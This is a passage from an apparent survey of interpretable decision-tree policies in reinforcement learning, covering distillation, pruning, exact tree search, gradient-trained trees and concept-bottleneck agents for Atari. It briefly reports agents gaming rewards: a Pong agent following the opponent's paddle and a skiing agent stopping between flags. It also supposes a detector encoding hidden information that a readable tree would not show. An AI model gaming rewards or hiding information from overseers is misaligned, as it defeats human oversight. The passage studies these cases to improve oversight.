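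Neither example shows that real networks have such boundaries. The torque in a robot's knee probably doesn't depend on the parity of twenty switches. The diagonal is more realistic, since controllers often weigh a position against a speed, but the calculation counts every part of the square equally. If the agent keeps to a few routes, a tree needs fine steps only where those routes come near the diagonal.

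Both limits also apply to the tree's agreement with the policy, not to its return. The staircase tree makes its mistakes near the diagonal, where the two edges are almost equally far away. With L leaves, it lengthens the average trip by 1/(6L²). A tree with ten leaves is wrong in 5% of the square but adds only about 0.5% to the average distance.

### Readability measured by computer

Studying how these limits affect trained agents requires measuring readability across many policies, and testing people on each one would be expensive. Kohler and colleagues looked for readability measures that a computer can calculate. They distilled axis-parallel and oblique trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes.

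Kohler and colleagues first "unfolded" every policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that carries out each operation in turn. Without this step, policies of the same class got almost the same measurements because of shortcuts in the software library, even if one had many times more parameters than another. They then measured the time each program takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's length in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These measurements correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability.

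The two measures rank policies differently. Trees are more readable than neural networks when judged by time, because the program follows only one path through the tree. Judged by bytes, a network can score as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, much as Lipton warned. Kohler and colleagues also cite in their method's favour its agreement with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models built on equations. But people, unlike processors, find it harder to multiply two decimals than to compare them. The byte count also doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to the reader.

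Kohler and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict how readable a task's policies are from seven attributes of the task, such as episode length and the number of available actions. The number of features in the state was the strongest predictor, accounting for 81% of the model's predictive importance for time and 36% for size. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a weighted sum gets longer with every feature, whereas each test in an ordinary tree uses only one. With only 16 tasks, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction of the effect agrees with the geometry of the tilted plane.

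Fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 state features, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17. No distilled policy reached the score that counted as solving Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 features and 18 actions. However, no tree had more than 128 nodes, and only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games. The result shows that small policies do not easily solve Seaquest, but not whether a tree of 2,000 nodes could.

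No class of policy was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best balance of return and readability on the lunar lander, and a tree did so on Pong. A developer who decides in advance to use a tree may therefore end up with a policy that is less readable than the alternatives.

### Larger trees, and pruning them back

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, gave trees more room. They distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, then tried to shrink them. Before any pruning, the average returns on some of their tasks were:

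| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Swimmer, a jointed swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Cart-Pole | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |

The tree achieved 56% of the network's return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is the probable cause. Both robots have 17 state features and six motors. A leaf normally holds one fixed setting for each motor, so a tree has to approximate smooth changes in force with a series of jumps, in many dimensions at once. On Swimmer, which has only eight features and two motors, the tree's return was no lower than the network's.

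*Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis by Polenciuc (2025), also found that small trees performed much worse than large ones. Polenciuc fitted trees to recorded runs of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a hopping robot. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the best trees in the smallest group, most with no more than 8 leaves, scored 8.0 on average. With up to 32 leaves they scored 10.7, with up to 1,024 leaves 29.3, and with no limit on leaves 63.6. An ensemble of 1,000 trees fitted to the same records scored 76.8. Polenciuc treats 32 leaves as about the most that a person can follow, and trees of that size scored about a seventh as high as the ensemble. The single trees also took a target return as an input and reacted erratically when it changed, so size may not explain the whole gap.

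Pruning starts from a large tree and removes branches. The simplest step that Ringer and Tokic use costs nothing. If both leaves under a node have the same action, they replace the node with a single leaf, and the policy stays exactly the same. Their main method goes further and uses the agent's experience:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
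3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Keep the change if the return has fallen by no more than a set tolerance and is still above a fixed minimum. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half.
5. Repeat until no node can go without breaking one of these limits.

On a version of the lunar lander with continuous controls, the original tree had 1,024 leaves and earned a return of 236.5, about 90% of the network's. Pruned to 32 leaves, it earned 206.4, or 78%. Pruning made the tree much easier to read for a modest loss in return, but the figures are noisy. The same tree earned only about 137 to 164 when it had been pruned to between 116 and 126 leaves, and 168.2 with 31 leaves. Returns also varied between episodes by around 100 points or more. A developer who picks the tree with the highest return from such a series will partly be selecting for chance, and should test that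 tree again on new episodes.

On most tasks, return declined as pruning went on, then dropped sharply once the tree shrank below some size. On a few, such as Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, return rose for a while. Ringer and Tokic suggest that this happened because the removed branches had fitted quirks in the data.

Removing the least visited nodes can make an agent less safe. Suppose one branch of a tree makes the agent brake. The agent needs this branch in one episode out of 200, and without it that episode ends with no reward. Removing the branch lowers the average return by 0.5%, so an algorithm with a tolerance of 1% would accept the change. Ringer and Tokic know that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the return at every step, but checking the average can't protect a branch that is rarely needed. A developer could list branches that must be kept,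 or measure the return separately in emergencies. Their study doesn't report how often a pruned tree agrees with the network, so its results apply to trees that control the agent and provide little evidence about surrogates.

### When a small tree loses nothing

A tree can match or beat its teacher, as in Swimmer and the lunar lander. Roth and colleagues found that the wrong training target can produce large trees. Some older methods kept adding splits to represent the value of each action accurately. Roth and colleagues instead added a split only when it would raise the whole policy's estimated return by enough. In a simulated robot navigation task, their trees had about a tenth as many nodes as those from an older method and earned higher returns.

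For mazes there is a proof. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, show that a shallow tree can be an optimal policy. Their maze has d dimensions and k obstacles, which are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The agent moves one unit at a time along an axis and has to reach a goal in as few moves as possible. For every such maze there is an optimal tree whose depth is at most of the order of

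log k + 2^d

In two dimensions, then, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few tests to the longest path. The construction works as follows in a flat maze:

1. Extend each side of each obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines cut the maze into rectangles, none of which is partly blocked.
2. Treat the points where lines cross as the stops on a map, and compute the shortest distance from every stop to the goal.
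3. Build a tree that finds the agent's rectangle by repeated halving, first on x and then on y. This part contributes the log k.
4. Compare the four corners of that rectangle. For each corner, add the distance from the agent to the corner's own distance from the goal, and go to the corner with the lowest total. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which explains the other term.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that going through corners never lengthens the trip. Mansour and colleagues take any shortest route and shift it, section by section and without changing its length, until it leaves each rectangle at a corner. A maze usually has many shortest routes, and the theorem relies on the freedom to choose one that a shallow tree can express. The designer of a tree policy can make that choice, but a surrogate has to describe the route that the network happened to learn.

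The theorem also has narrow assumptions. The location of every obstacle must be known. The agent's moves must either always succeed or fail with the same probability everywhere, and a failed move must leave the agent where it was. The comparisons in step 4 combine several coordinates, so the tree needs oblique tests. The term 2^d is small in two or three dimensions, but it would exceed 130,000 for a state with 17 features. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold outside mazes.

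They also measure complexity by depth alone. With 100 obstacles in a flat maze, there can be about 200 lines in each direction, forming about 40,000 rectangles. Finding the right rectangle takes up to 16 tests, and choosing a corner takes three more. A person could work out the agent's next move in about 19 steps, but could never read the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues raise this kind of objection when they ask how anyone can be sure such trees are interpretable.

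### Nodes, paths and redundant tests

The maze tree is simple by one measure and enormous by another, so the choice of measure matters. Most papers on tree policies report the number of nodes or leaves. Kohler and colleagues criticise this because choosing an action involves only the nodes on one path. Ringer and Tokic, who use leaf count themselves, doubt that it is enough, since a larger tree with clear tests may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure tests.

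The best measure depends on the overseer's task. Path length matters most to someone who has to predict or explain a single action. Total size matters more to someone looking for faults by eye, who has to check every leaf. Someone following a whole episode by hand repeats the work at every step. In the maze with 100 obstacles, following 200 moves would take up to 3,800 tests if the reader started from the root each time. Mansour and colleagues point out that the reader doesn't need to restart, because the agent can repeat an action until it reaches the corner, and the next leaf then follows directly.

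Even path length can overstate what a reader needs to know. A path may test height three times just to narrow it to a range, which a reader can take in as a single fact. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) mentions a measure by Souza and colleagues that accounts for this by counting the distinct features on a path. Other tests on a path may have no bearing on the action. In the four-cell grid, the network goes right from the bottom left cell and down everywhere else. A tree that copies it by testing x first gives the top left cell the path "x ≤ 1, y > 1, so go down". But the network also goes down in the top right cell, so "y > 1" is a sufficient reason and the test on x is redundant.

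Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that some rules make such tests unavoidable. An exact tree for the rule "brake if any of ten sensors detects an obstacle" has to check the sensors one after another. Whatever the order, if only the last sensor checked detects an obstacle, the path also includes the nine that detected nothing, although the last one alone is reason enough to brake. With m sensors, the longest path to "brake" has m tests, of which only one is needed to justify braking.

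Redundant tests are also common in practice. Izza and colleagues built trees with two existing programs, and on average 32.1% of paths contained redundant tests with one program and 46.9% with the other. In trees that other researchers had optimised to be as small as possible, 55% to 75% of paths contained them. One path in these trees tested five features when two were sufficient. All of these trees classify data, and Izza and colleagues did not measure how often redundancy occurs in agent policies, but the proof applies to any decision tree, including one that chooses actions.

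Redundant tests are easy to remove from an explanation. For each feature on a path, an algorithm lets that feature take any value and checks whether the tree could then reach a leaf with a different action. If it could not, the algorithm drops the feature. Izza and colleagues processed a whole tree in less than a third of a second on average. One action may have several sufficient reasons, so the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features.

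An overseer who asks why a tree policy made the agent brake can therefore get a short, exact answer even when the paths are long. But the tree still has all its leaves, so an overseer who wants to know every situation in which the agent might fail to brake must check as many of them as before.

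## Training a tree directly on the task

When a developer distils a network into a tree, the agent's behaviour is fixed before the developer knows how large a tree it needs. The network may have learned a policy that needs a large tree when an equally good policy would fit in a small one. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a tree of depth two can express an optimal policy, but the optimal policy that a standard solver computes does not fit even in a tree of depth five.

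A developer can avoid this problem by training the tree on the task itself instead of having it copy a network. The tree is then the policy, so this method can't help an overseer judge a network that is already running.

### The best small tree and the best copy

On the four-cell grid, a tree of depth one is optimal, yet copying an optimal expert can fail to find it. Kohler and colleagues trace the failure to the goal cell, where all four actions are equally good. Suppose the expert goes right in the two left-hand cells, down at the top right, and left in the goal cell. It uses three different actions, and a tree of depth one has only two leaves. Most of the expert's records come from the goal cell, because the agent remains there, so the fitted tree is

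```
              x ≤ 1 ?
             /       \
           yes        no
            |          |
          right       left
```

An agent that starts at the top left and follows this tree goes right, then left, then right again, and never reaches the goal. The tree gets the top right cell wrong because it was fitted to match an action in another cell, where the choice of action makes no difference.

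Kohler and colleagues trained 100 experts with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. All the experts were optimal, but their actions in the goal cell depended on how the program broke ties. When it took the first of the tied actions in a fixed list, most experts went left in the goal cell, and DAgger and VIPER found the optimal tree less often. When it broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the optimal tree. VIPER's weights should make the goal cell irrelevant, since no action there loses any reward, but this works only if the estimates for the four actions are equal.

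Random tie-breaking has no downside, but it can't help when the expert's policy is strictly better than anything a small tree can express. Topin and colleagues built such a task, a road 50 units long with three lanes. Lane one gives 10% less reward per unit than the other two, which have potholes, one every 1.5 units on average. Hitting a pothole reduces the return by 5. The best policy weaves between lanes two and three and gets a return of 50, but it needs a large tree to record where the potholes are. A tree with the single leaf "lane one" gets 45. A single-leaf copy of the weaving expert would choose lane two or three, whichever the expert used more, and would hit about 17 potholes, for a return of about −33. With a tight limit on size, the best tree follows a different strategy from the expert's, and the developer can't discover that strategy through imitation.

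### Questions as actions

Topin and colleagues proposed a way to find such trees with ordinary reinforcement learning. They wrap the task in a larger one, called an iterative bounding Markov decision process (IBMDP), in which the agent has to ask questions before it acts. On the grid it works like this:

1. At the start of each decision, the policy receives only the widest possible bounds on the agent's position: x is between 0 and 2, and y is between 0 and 2.
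2. The agent can take an information-gathering action, such as testing whether x ≤ 1. It doesn't move. At the top left the answer is yes, so the bounds on x narrow to 0 and 1, and the agent receives a fixed reward ζ for the test.
3. The agent can test again or take an ordinary action, such as going right. An ordinary action moves the agent, earns whatever reward the task gives, and resets the bounds to their widest values.

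A series of tests followed by an ordinary action corresponds to one path through a tree. Topin and colleagues make ζ a small penalty, so that the agent runs a test only if the result adds more reward than the penalty takes away. They also limit the tests to a few thresholds for each feature, evenly spaced between its current bounds.

During training, the policy can be a neural network that takes the bounds as its input. To extract the tree, a program gives the trained network the widest bounds and reads off its action. If the action is a test, the program creates a node, narrows the bounds once for "yes" and once for "no", and repeats the procedure for each. If the action is ordinary, the program creates a leaf. On the grid, this takes three queries. The network tests x ≤ 1 at the widest bounds, goes right when x is between 0 and 1, and goes down when x is between 1 and 2. The developer can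 then discard the network, because the tree reproduces its behaviour exactly. If the network keeps choosing tests for ever, the extraction never finishes, so developers usually limit the tree's depth.

The training algorithm must also change. Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the value of the next observation. In an IBMDP, the next observation after any ordinary action is the widest bounds, so it doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second value function that receives the agent's true state. This function helps train the policy, but the policy still depends only on the bounds.

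This worked well in experiments. On Cart-Pole with a depth limit of two, the trees' average scores ranged from 198.7 to 200 out of 200, and VIPER scored 200. In a simulated production task, where the agent must make items in the right order, the trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with about 6 for VIPER, at almost the same return. On the pothole road, the version trained with PPO produced trees with an average depth of 1.04 and a return of 45.4, so it had mostly learned to stay in the safe lane. Another version had an average return of 49.2, but with a depth of 9.7.

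### Learning without seeing the state

The policy must not receive the agent's true coordinates, because the agent could then act on them directly and would have no reason to ask questions. The wrapped task is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent acts on incomplete information about the state. In most such problems, remembering earlier observations helps, but a tree policy has no memory because each decision starts again at the root. It also has to take the same action every time it reaches the same node. Training a tree in an IBMDP therefore means finding the best deterministic policy without memory, an equivalence that Kohler and colleagues were the first to spell out.

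Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best policy of this type is NP-hard in general, even with full knowledge of the task's rules. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. The grid has nine possible sets of bounds and six actions (four moves and two tests), which gives 6⁹, or about ten million, policies. A computer could check them all, so NP-hardness can't explain why learning fails on the grid, though it suggests that larger tasks will be difficult. Two other obstacles arise even with four cells.

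First, the values of actions depend on one another. At the widest bounds, the agent could be in any of the four cells. "Down" is the right move at the top right and useless at the bottom left, so its estimated value is an average that depends on how often the agent is in each cell, which depends on the rest of the policy. When the algorithm changes one action, it can shift the values of all the others.

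Second, acting at random can beat every tree. Kohler and colleagues count each test as a full time step, so tests delay the rewards that follow. With ζ = 0.5 and a starting cell chosen at random, the best tree has a value of about 74 in the wrapped task. An agent that chooses between "right" and "down" by coin flip, without testing anything, gets about 98. On the original grid, where tests take no time, the tree does better, averaging 99.0 to the random agent's 98.3. Topin and colleagues had included a separate discount factor for tests, which can be set close to 1 to avoid this distortion. Kohler and colleagues used a single discount factor, so their grid experiments put the method at a greater disadvantage than its original design would.

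Those experiments trained agents with 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, repeating each run 100 times for each algorithm. The most common result was a tree with a single leaf, which has a value of about 50. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning produced such a tree almost every time.

They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of training settings, with up to a million steps per run. Q-learning found the optimal tree in 3% of runs. On the plain grid, with the coordinates visible, it found an optimal policy in 50% of runs. It also succeeded in 50% of runs on the wrapped task when the policy could see the coordinates, so hiding the state caused the problem, rather than the extra test actions.

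The 3% is an average over all the settings, including poor ones. With the best settings, Q-learning with a second value function, like the one Topin and colleagues added, found the optimal tree in all ten runs. So the method can work on the grid, but a developer who doesn't already know the answer would have to search hundreds of settings for one that works.

Kohler and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original Cart-Pole results. With the best settings they found, trees trained with PPO averaged 139 out of 200, and those trained with DQN averaged 53. The best individual trees scored 175 and 160, respectively, but the most common ones repeated one push or one test forever and scored about 10. A typical tree obtained by imitation scored 185, and the best scored 200. The original paper did not specify some details, including how it enforced the depth limit, so differences in implementation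 may explain part of the gap between the original and reproduced results.

The method did succeed on a classification task, in which the agent labels four data points and the next point is random whatever label it gives. The mix of points that fit each set of bounds therefore never changes, so the values of the actions stay fixed and the task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard algorithms consistently found the best tree for this task. Kohler and colleagues conclude that partial observability is the main obstacle in the other tasks.

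In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tested two algorithms on classification tasks with 16 data points and a best tree of depth two. Both algorithms used neural networks for the policy and its values, and neither found the best tree consistently. Kohler et al. attributed this mainly to approximation errors in the networks. A later successful experiment used a table with a separate entry for each set of bounds, but such a table becomes impractical when a task has many features and thresholds.

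### Exact search with a known model

If a developer has a complete description of the task, including the probability of every transition, a solver can search for the best tree without any trial and error. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with a method called OMDT. Its main variable, x(s,a), measures how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The solver maximises the return

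Σ x(s,a) R(s,a), summed over all states and actions,

under the condition that, for every state s,

Σₐ x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P is the transition rule, and the last sum runs over every previous state s′ and action a′. The condition requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters. Further conditions give each tree node one feature and one threshold, give each leaf one action, and set x(s,a) to zero unless s ends up in a leaf with action a.

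While it runs, the solver keeps the best tree so far and an upper limit on the return of any tree of that size. When the best tree's return equals that limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that size is better. None of the other methods described so far gives a developer this information, so a poor result from VIPER could mean that the task needs a larger tree or that VIPER missed a good small one.

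Vos and Verwer tested trees of depth three, with at most seven decision nodes and eight leaves, on 13 small tasks, and in eight the trees came close to the best policy of any size. With two hours per task, the solver proved its tree optimal in seven tasks, and OMDT matched or beat VIPER trees of the same depth in 11. On a task where a robot crosses a three-dimensional grid, an exact copy of the optimal policy needed 68 decision nodes, but a tree with seven did equally well. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is that of an optimal one.

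| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 cells | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

On the frozen lake, the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into holes. The expert often crosses the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of the tree's eight leaves to copy the expert's actions there. An agent controlled by the small tree never reached that side, because the tree had too few leaves left to steer it past the holes on the left. VIPER adds the states the tree visits to its training data, but it also keeps the states the expert visited.

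Greedy tree fitting probably caused the XOR result, although Vos and Verwer describe the gap as an inherent shortcoming of imitation. The task is a parity rule with two conditions, which a tree of depth two can express perfectly, so a small tree could have copied the expert. But neither condition is informative alone, so testing either one first doesn't improve the score that a greedy algorithm such as CART uses to choose splits. Fitting the same records with an optimal tree algorithm should remove that part of the gap without giving up imitation.

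OMDT's main drawback is its computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On a version of noughts and crosses with only 2,424 states, it still performed worse than VIPER after two hours. OMDT also needs the full transition model, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator.

Andriushchenko and colleagues handle larger tasks by splitting up the search. Their program, DTPAYNT, first computes the best policy in a set of policies, whether or not that policy is a tree. If it is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the set, since no tree in it can be better. Otherwise, the program checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can express the policy. It keeps the tree if there is one, and otherwise splits the set into smaller ones and repeats the process.

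One of their examples is a maze in which the agent slips in 10% of moves. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps. It keeps the agent away from an awkward corner of the maze and chooses poor actions in the few cells there. An overseer could well prefer the smaller tree even though it takes half a step longer on average, as long as nothing dangerous can happen in that corner.

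DTPAYNT can handle hundreds of thousands of states if a good small tree exists. It can also shrink a tree that another program produced. On a model with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 decision nodes to 22 and lost less than 1% of the optimal performance. In these trees, if a leaf holds an action that isn't available in the current state, the agent picks at random among the available ones.

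### Exact search with only a simulator

Many simulators can run a policy but can't list transition probabilities. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) finds optimal small trees for such simulators if they are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Its algorithm runs every possible tree in the simulator, starting with the smallest.

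The number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of decision nodes. With four features, ten thresholds for each and two actions, a given tree shape with three decision nodes has about a million versions, and one with seven has about 42 trillion. The algorithm therefore skips trees that would behave exactly like one it has already run. Suppose a tree tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the lowest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any decision, so the algorithm goes straight to 3. On Cart-Pole with trees of depth two, skipping these trees reduced the number it ran from 2.2 million to 49,000, and the time from about 3 seconds to 0.2.

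With trees of depth three and ten thresholds per feature, the average time for Cart-Pole rose to about 24 minutes. The guarantee covers only the listed thresholds and the starting states the developer chose (at most 100 in the experiments), so the tree could fail from any other starting state. "Optimal" refers only to how quickly the agent reaches its goal, or how long it keeps the pole up.

### Trees trained with gradients

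Exact search becomes too slow for large tasks. Developers normally train networks on such tasks by gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the return. This doesn't work directly for a tree, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no decisions. The return then stays the same, so developers can't use it to decide which way to move the threshold.

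*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) makes the tests soft. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the features and turns it into a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much each branch contributes to the output. Small changes in the weights then produce small changes in behaviour, so standard training works. But nobody can follow a single path through a soft tree, so after training the method hardens it by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node and the most likely action at each leaf.

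Hardening can change what the agent does. Say a node sends the agent right if 0.6 × angle + 0.4 × speed is above zero. With an angle of −0.1 and a speed of 0.5, the sum is 0.14, so the agent goes right. The hardened node only tests whether the angle is above zero, so it sends the agent left. The effect on average return varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|
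| Cart-Pole | 500 | 499.5 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| StarCraft II exercise | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 |

On the lunar lander, a working policy failed when it was converted to a readable tree. The hardened trees still did much better than trees cloned from the best model's records, which scored −280.9 on the lander and 66.3 on Cart-Pole. But when Vos and Verwer tried the same method on their 13 tasks, it did no better than acting at random.

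*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that avoids hardening. Its tree uses yes-or-no tests on single features throughout training. The algorithm treats these sharp steps as smooth only when it computes how to adjust the parameters. This approximation makes the adjustments less accurate, but the tree that earns the reward in training is the one people later read. A neural network estimates values during training but is not part of the final policy.

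SYMPOL's trees have about 50 nodes on average after automatic removal of redundant paths. Marton and colleagues report returns comparable to a neural network's in most of their tasks, and higher returns where the features are categorical rather than continuous. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the comparison and again ranks SYMPOL consistently among the best readable models, with its clearest advantages on the lunar lander task and a pendulum task.

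Training a tree is less stable than training a network, because changing the test at the root can send almost every state down a different path. Marton and colleagues compensate by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, and by averaging over larger batches. They describe SYMPOL as free of information loss, meaning that the displayed tree is the same as the trained one. But gradient descent can stop at a tree well short of the best of its size, and unlike OMDT, it provides no upper limit on performance that would reveal this.

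### Whether to imitate or train directly

Kohler and colleagues advise researchers to focus on imitation or on trees with a fixed structure, such as SYMPOL's, where the developer sets the depth and arrangement of nodes. They write that trying to overcome the partial observability of IBMDPs "seems like a bad research direction", since imitation already works well in practice. They add that the developer of an IBMDP must also choose which tests to offer and which ζ will produce a tree of the desired size, and that neither choice is obvious.

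For large tasks this is sensible advice. Imitation needs only a simulator and a trained network, and it often produces good trees if they can have hundreds of nodes. The case for imitation is weaker when the tree has to be small enough to read. In the frozen lake, the pothole road and the four-cell grid, imitation fails at that size even though a better tree of the same size exists. Fixing the tree's structure in advance also has a drawback, as Kohler and colleagues acknowledge. If the developer sets the depth too low, the tree can't express a good policy, and if the depth is too high, someone has to prune the result.

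The evidence against IBMDPs is also narrow. It comes mainly from one grid and Cart-Pole, and the best settings solved the grid every time. Still, there is little reason to start with an IBMDP, because a developer with a full model of a small task can use an exact solver, and one with only a simulator can try SYMPOL.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by distilling a network into a large tree and then searching for a much smaller one that does nearly as well. Andriushchenko and colleagues went from 236 nodes to 22 this way. Their search needs a model of the task.

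Exact optimisation could also let a developer forbid the agent from entering certain states, a safety advantage that imitation lacks. Without such a constraint, a tree that maximises average return may leave out a branch for rare emergencies, just as pruning can remove one. In OMDT, x(s,a) already measures how often the agent visits each state, so the developer could require it to be zero for every forbidden state. The solver would then return the best small tree that never enters those states, or prove that no tree of that size can avoid them. Either result would be only as reliable as the model of the task.

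## Inputs and rules that carry meaning: concepts, objects and programs

A reader can't understand even a three-node tree without knowing what its tests measure. Suppose one tree for a drone tests whether the altitude is at most 50 metres. A reader can picture the situation, compare the drone's reading with another instrument, and ask whether 50 metres is a sensible limit. Another tree tests whether feature 11, a number that a neural network computes from the camera image, is at most 0.37. A reader can follow this tree's paths just as easily, but can't tell which situations lead down each one. The trees that Qian and colleagues fitted to Atari agents have inputs of this second kind.

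With its two stages written out, the drone's policy is

π(s) = tree(perception(s))

The tree replaces only the last stage of the network, so perception is as opaque as before. An overseer who checks every leaf learns what the drone does for each value of feature 11, but not which scenes produce those values. Naming the features helps only if the names are accurate. If a car's perception network outputs "no pedestrian ahead" while someone is crossing, the car won't brake even if every leaf of its tree is correct.

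### Lists of objects

Many researchers working on Atari games replace the pixels with a list of the objects on the screen. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes each object by properties such as its type, size, colour, and current and previous coordinates. A tree can then test a property such as the height of the ball.

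Their lists come from OCAtari, a program that reads object positions from the game's memory instead of the screen. This makes perception almost perfect, unlike that of a robot with a camera. To imitate a worse detector, they gave each detection a 5% chance of failing and added random errors to the coordinates, with a standard deviation of three pixels. Agents trained on the noisy lists did about as well as before on eight of nine games, and noticeably worse on Kangaroo. These agents chose their actions with small neural networks, so the result doesn't show how well a tree would perform with noisy lists.

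An agent can't respond to anything missing from its list of objects. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, an agent can't learn to act on its oxygen level if the list leaves out the oxygen bar (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*). Object detectors may also treat the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze as background and leave them off the list.

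A short list of inputs can also reassure an overseer. For *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*, Kolonin (2026) wrote a simple vision routine for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The routine finds the patches of pixels that differ from the background and keeps only the horizontal positions of the ball and the paddle. Anyone who reads it can see that nothing else in the image can affect the agent's moves. The agent averaged 544 points out of a possible 864 when it reused moves recorded from a hand-written player, and 787 when it went on learning from its successes and failures. A person can read the vision routine as well as the rule, but only because Breakout has a plain background, whereas camera images usually need a trained detector.

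### Concept bottlenecks and the opponent's paddle

In a concept bottleneck, the part of the model that makes the decision receives only named quantities. Delfosse and colleagues built agents of this type, which they call SCoBots, in three stages:

1. A detector turns the screen into a list of objects.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one.
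3. An action selector chooses a move from these relations. Delfosse and colleagues train it as a small neural network, then distil it into a tree with VIPER.

The second stage matters more for trees than for networks. Removing the relations lowered the trees' scores on six of the nine games, but had a significant effect on the networks in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, while an axis-parallel tree has to approximate it with a series of splits on single coordinates.

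SCoBots averaged 17.5 points on Pong and 4,050 on Kangaroo, while a network trained on pixels averaged 16.4 and 790. The network's Kangaroo score is a poor measure of what networks can do, because the same kind of network scored 13,297 on an older version of the game.

On Pong, the tree exposed a fault in the agent's policy. At one point in a game, the tree's decision path depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996, so an agent that lines up with that paddle is usually in the right place to hit the ball.

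To check this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary networks trained on pixels. The networks' importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the action, had looked sensible because they marked the ball and both paddles. The researchers then repaired the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the object list and training again. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

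This is good evidence that a readable tree can help an overseer. High scores had hidden the fault in one of the most studied games in the field, and a person found it by reading one path. But the tree only suggested the fault, and an experiment was needed to confirm it. The reader also had to judge that the opponent's paddle was the wrong thing to watch, because the tree can't show that.

Developers can also use named concepts to write extra rewards, though these can go wrong like any others. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, so that it would pass between them. Instead, it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

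### What a name leaves out

The label "opponent's paddle" was accurate, but the tree used the paddle's position as a proxy for information about the ball. A reader who relied on the label might have concluded that the agent was trying to outmanoeuvre its opponent. Any named input can stand in for another that it correlates with, as race may have done in ProPublica's model of COMPAS. A developer can look for such cases by computing the correlations between inputs, then breaking the strongest ones in a simulator to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

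A learned detector can carry hidden information in another way. Suppose a network estimates the ball's height, and the developer trains it together with the action selector to raise the return. If estimates of 80.0 and 80.4 are both accurate enough, training could teach the network to output 80.4 when the opponent is out of position and 80.0 when it isn't. A test of "height ≤ 80.2" would then depend on the opponent, but the tree wouldn't show this. Training the detector separately, as the design of SCoBots allows, removes the incentive. Delfosse and colleagues also left out the "residual" layer that some concept-based agents use, which passes unnamed information straight to the action selector.

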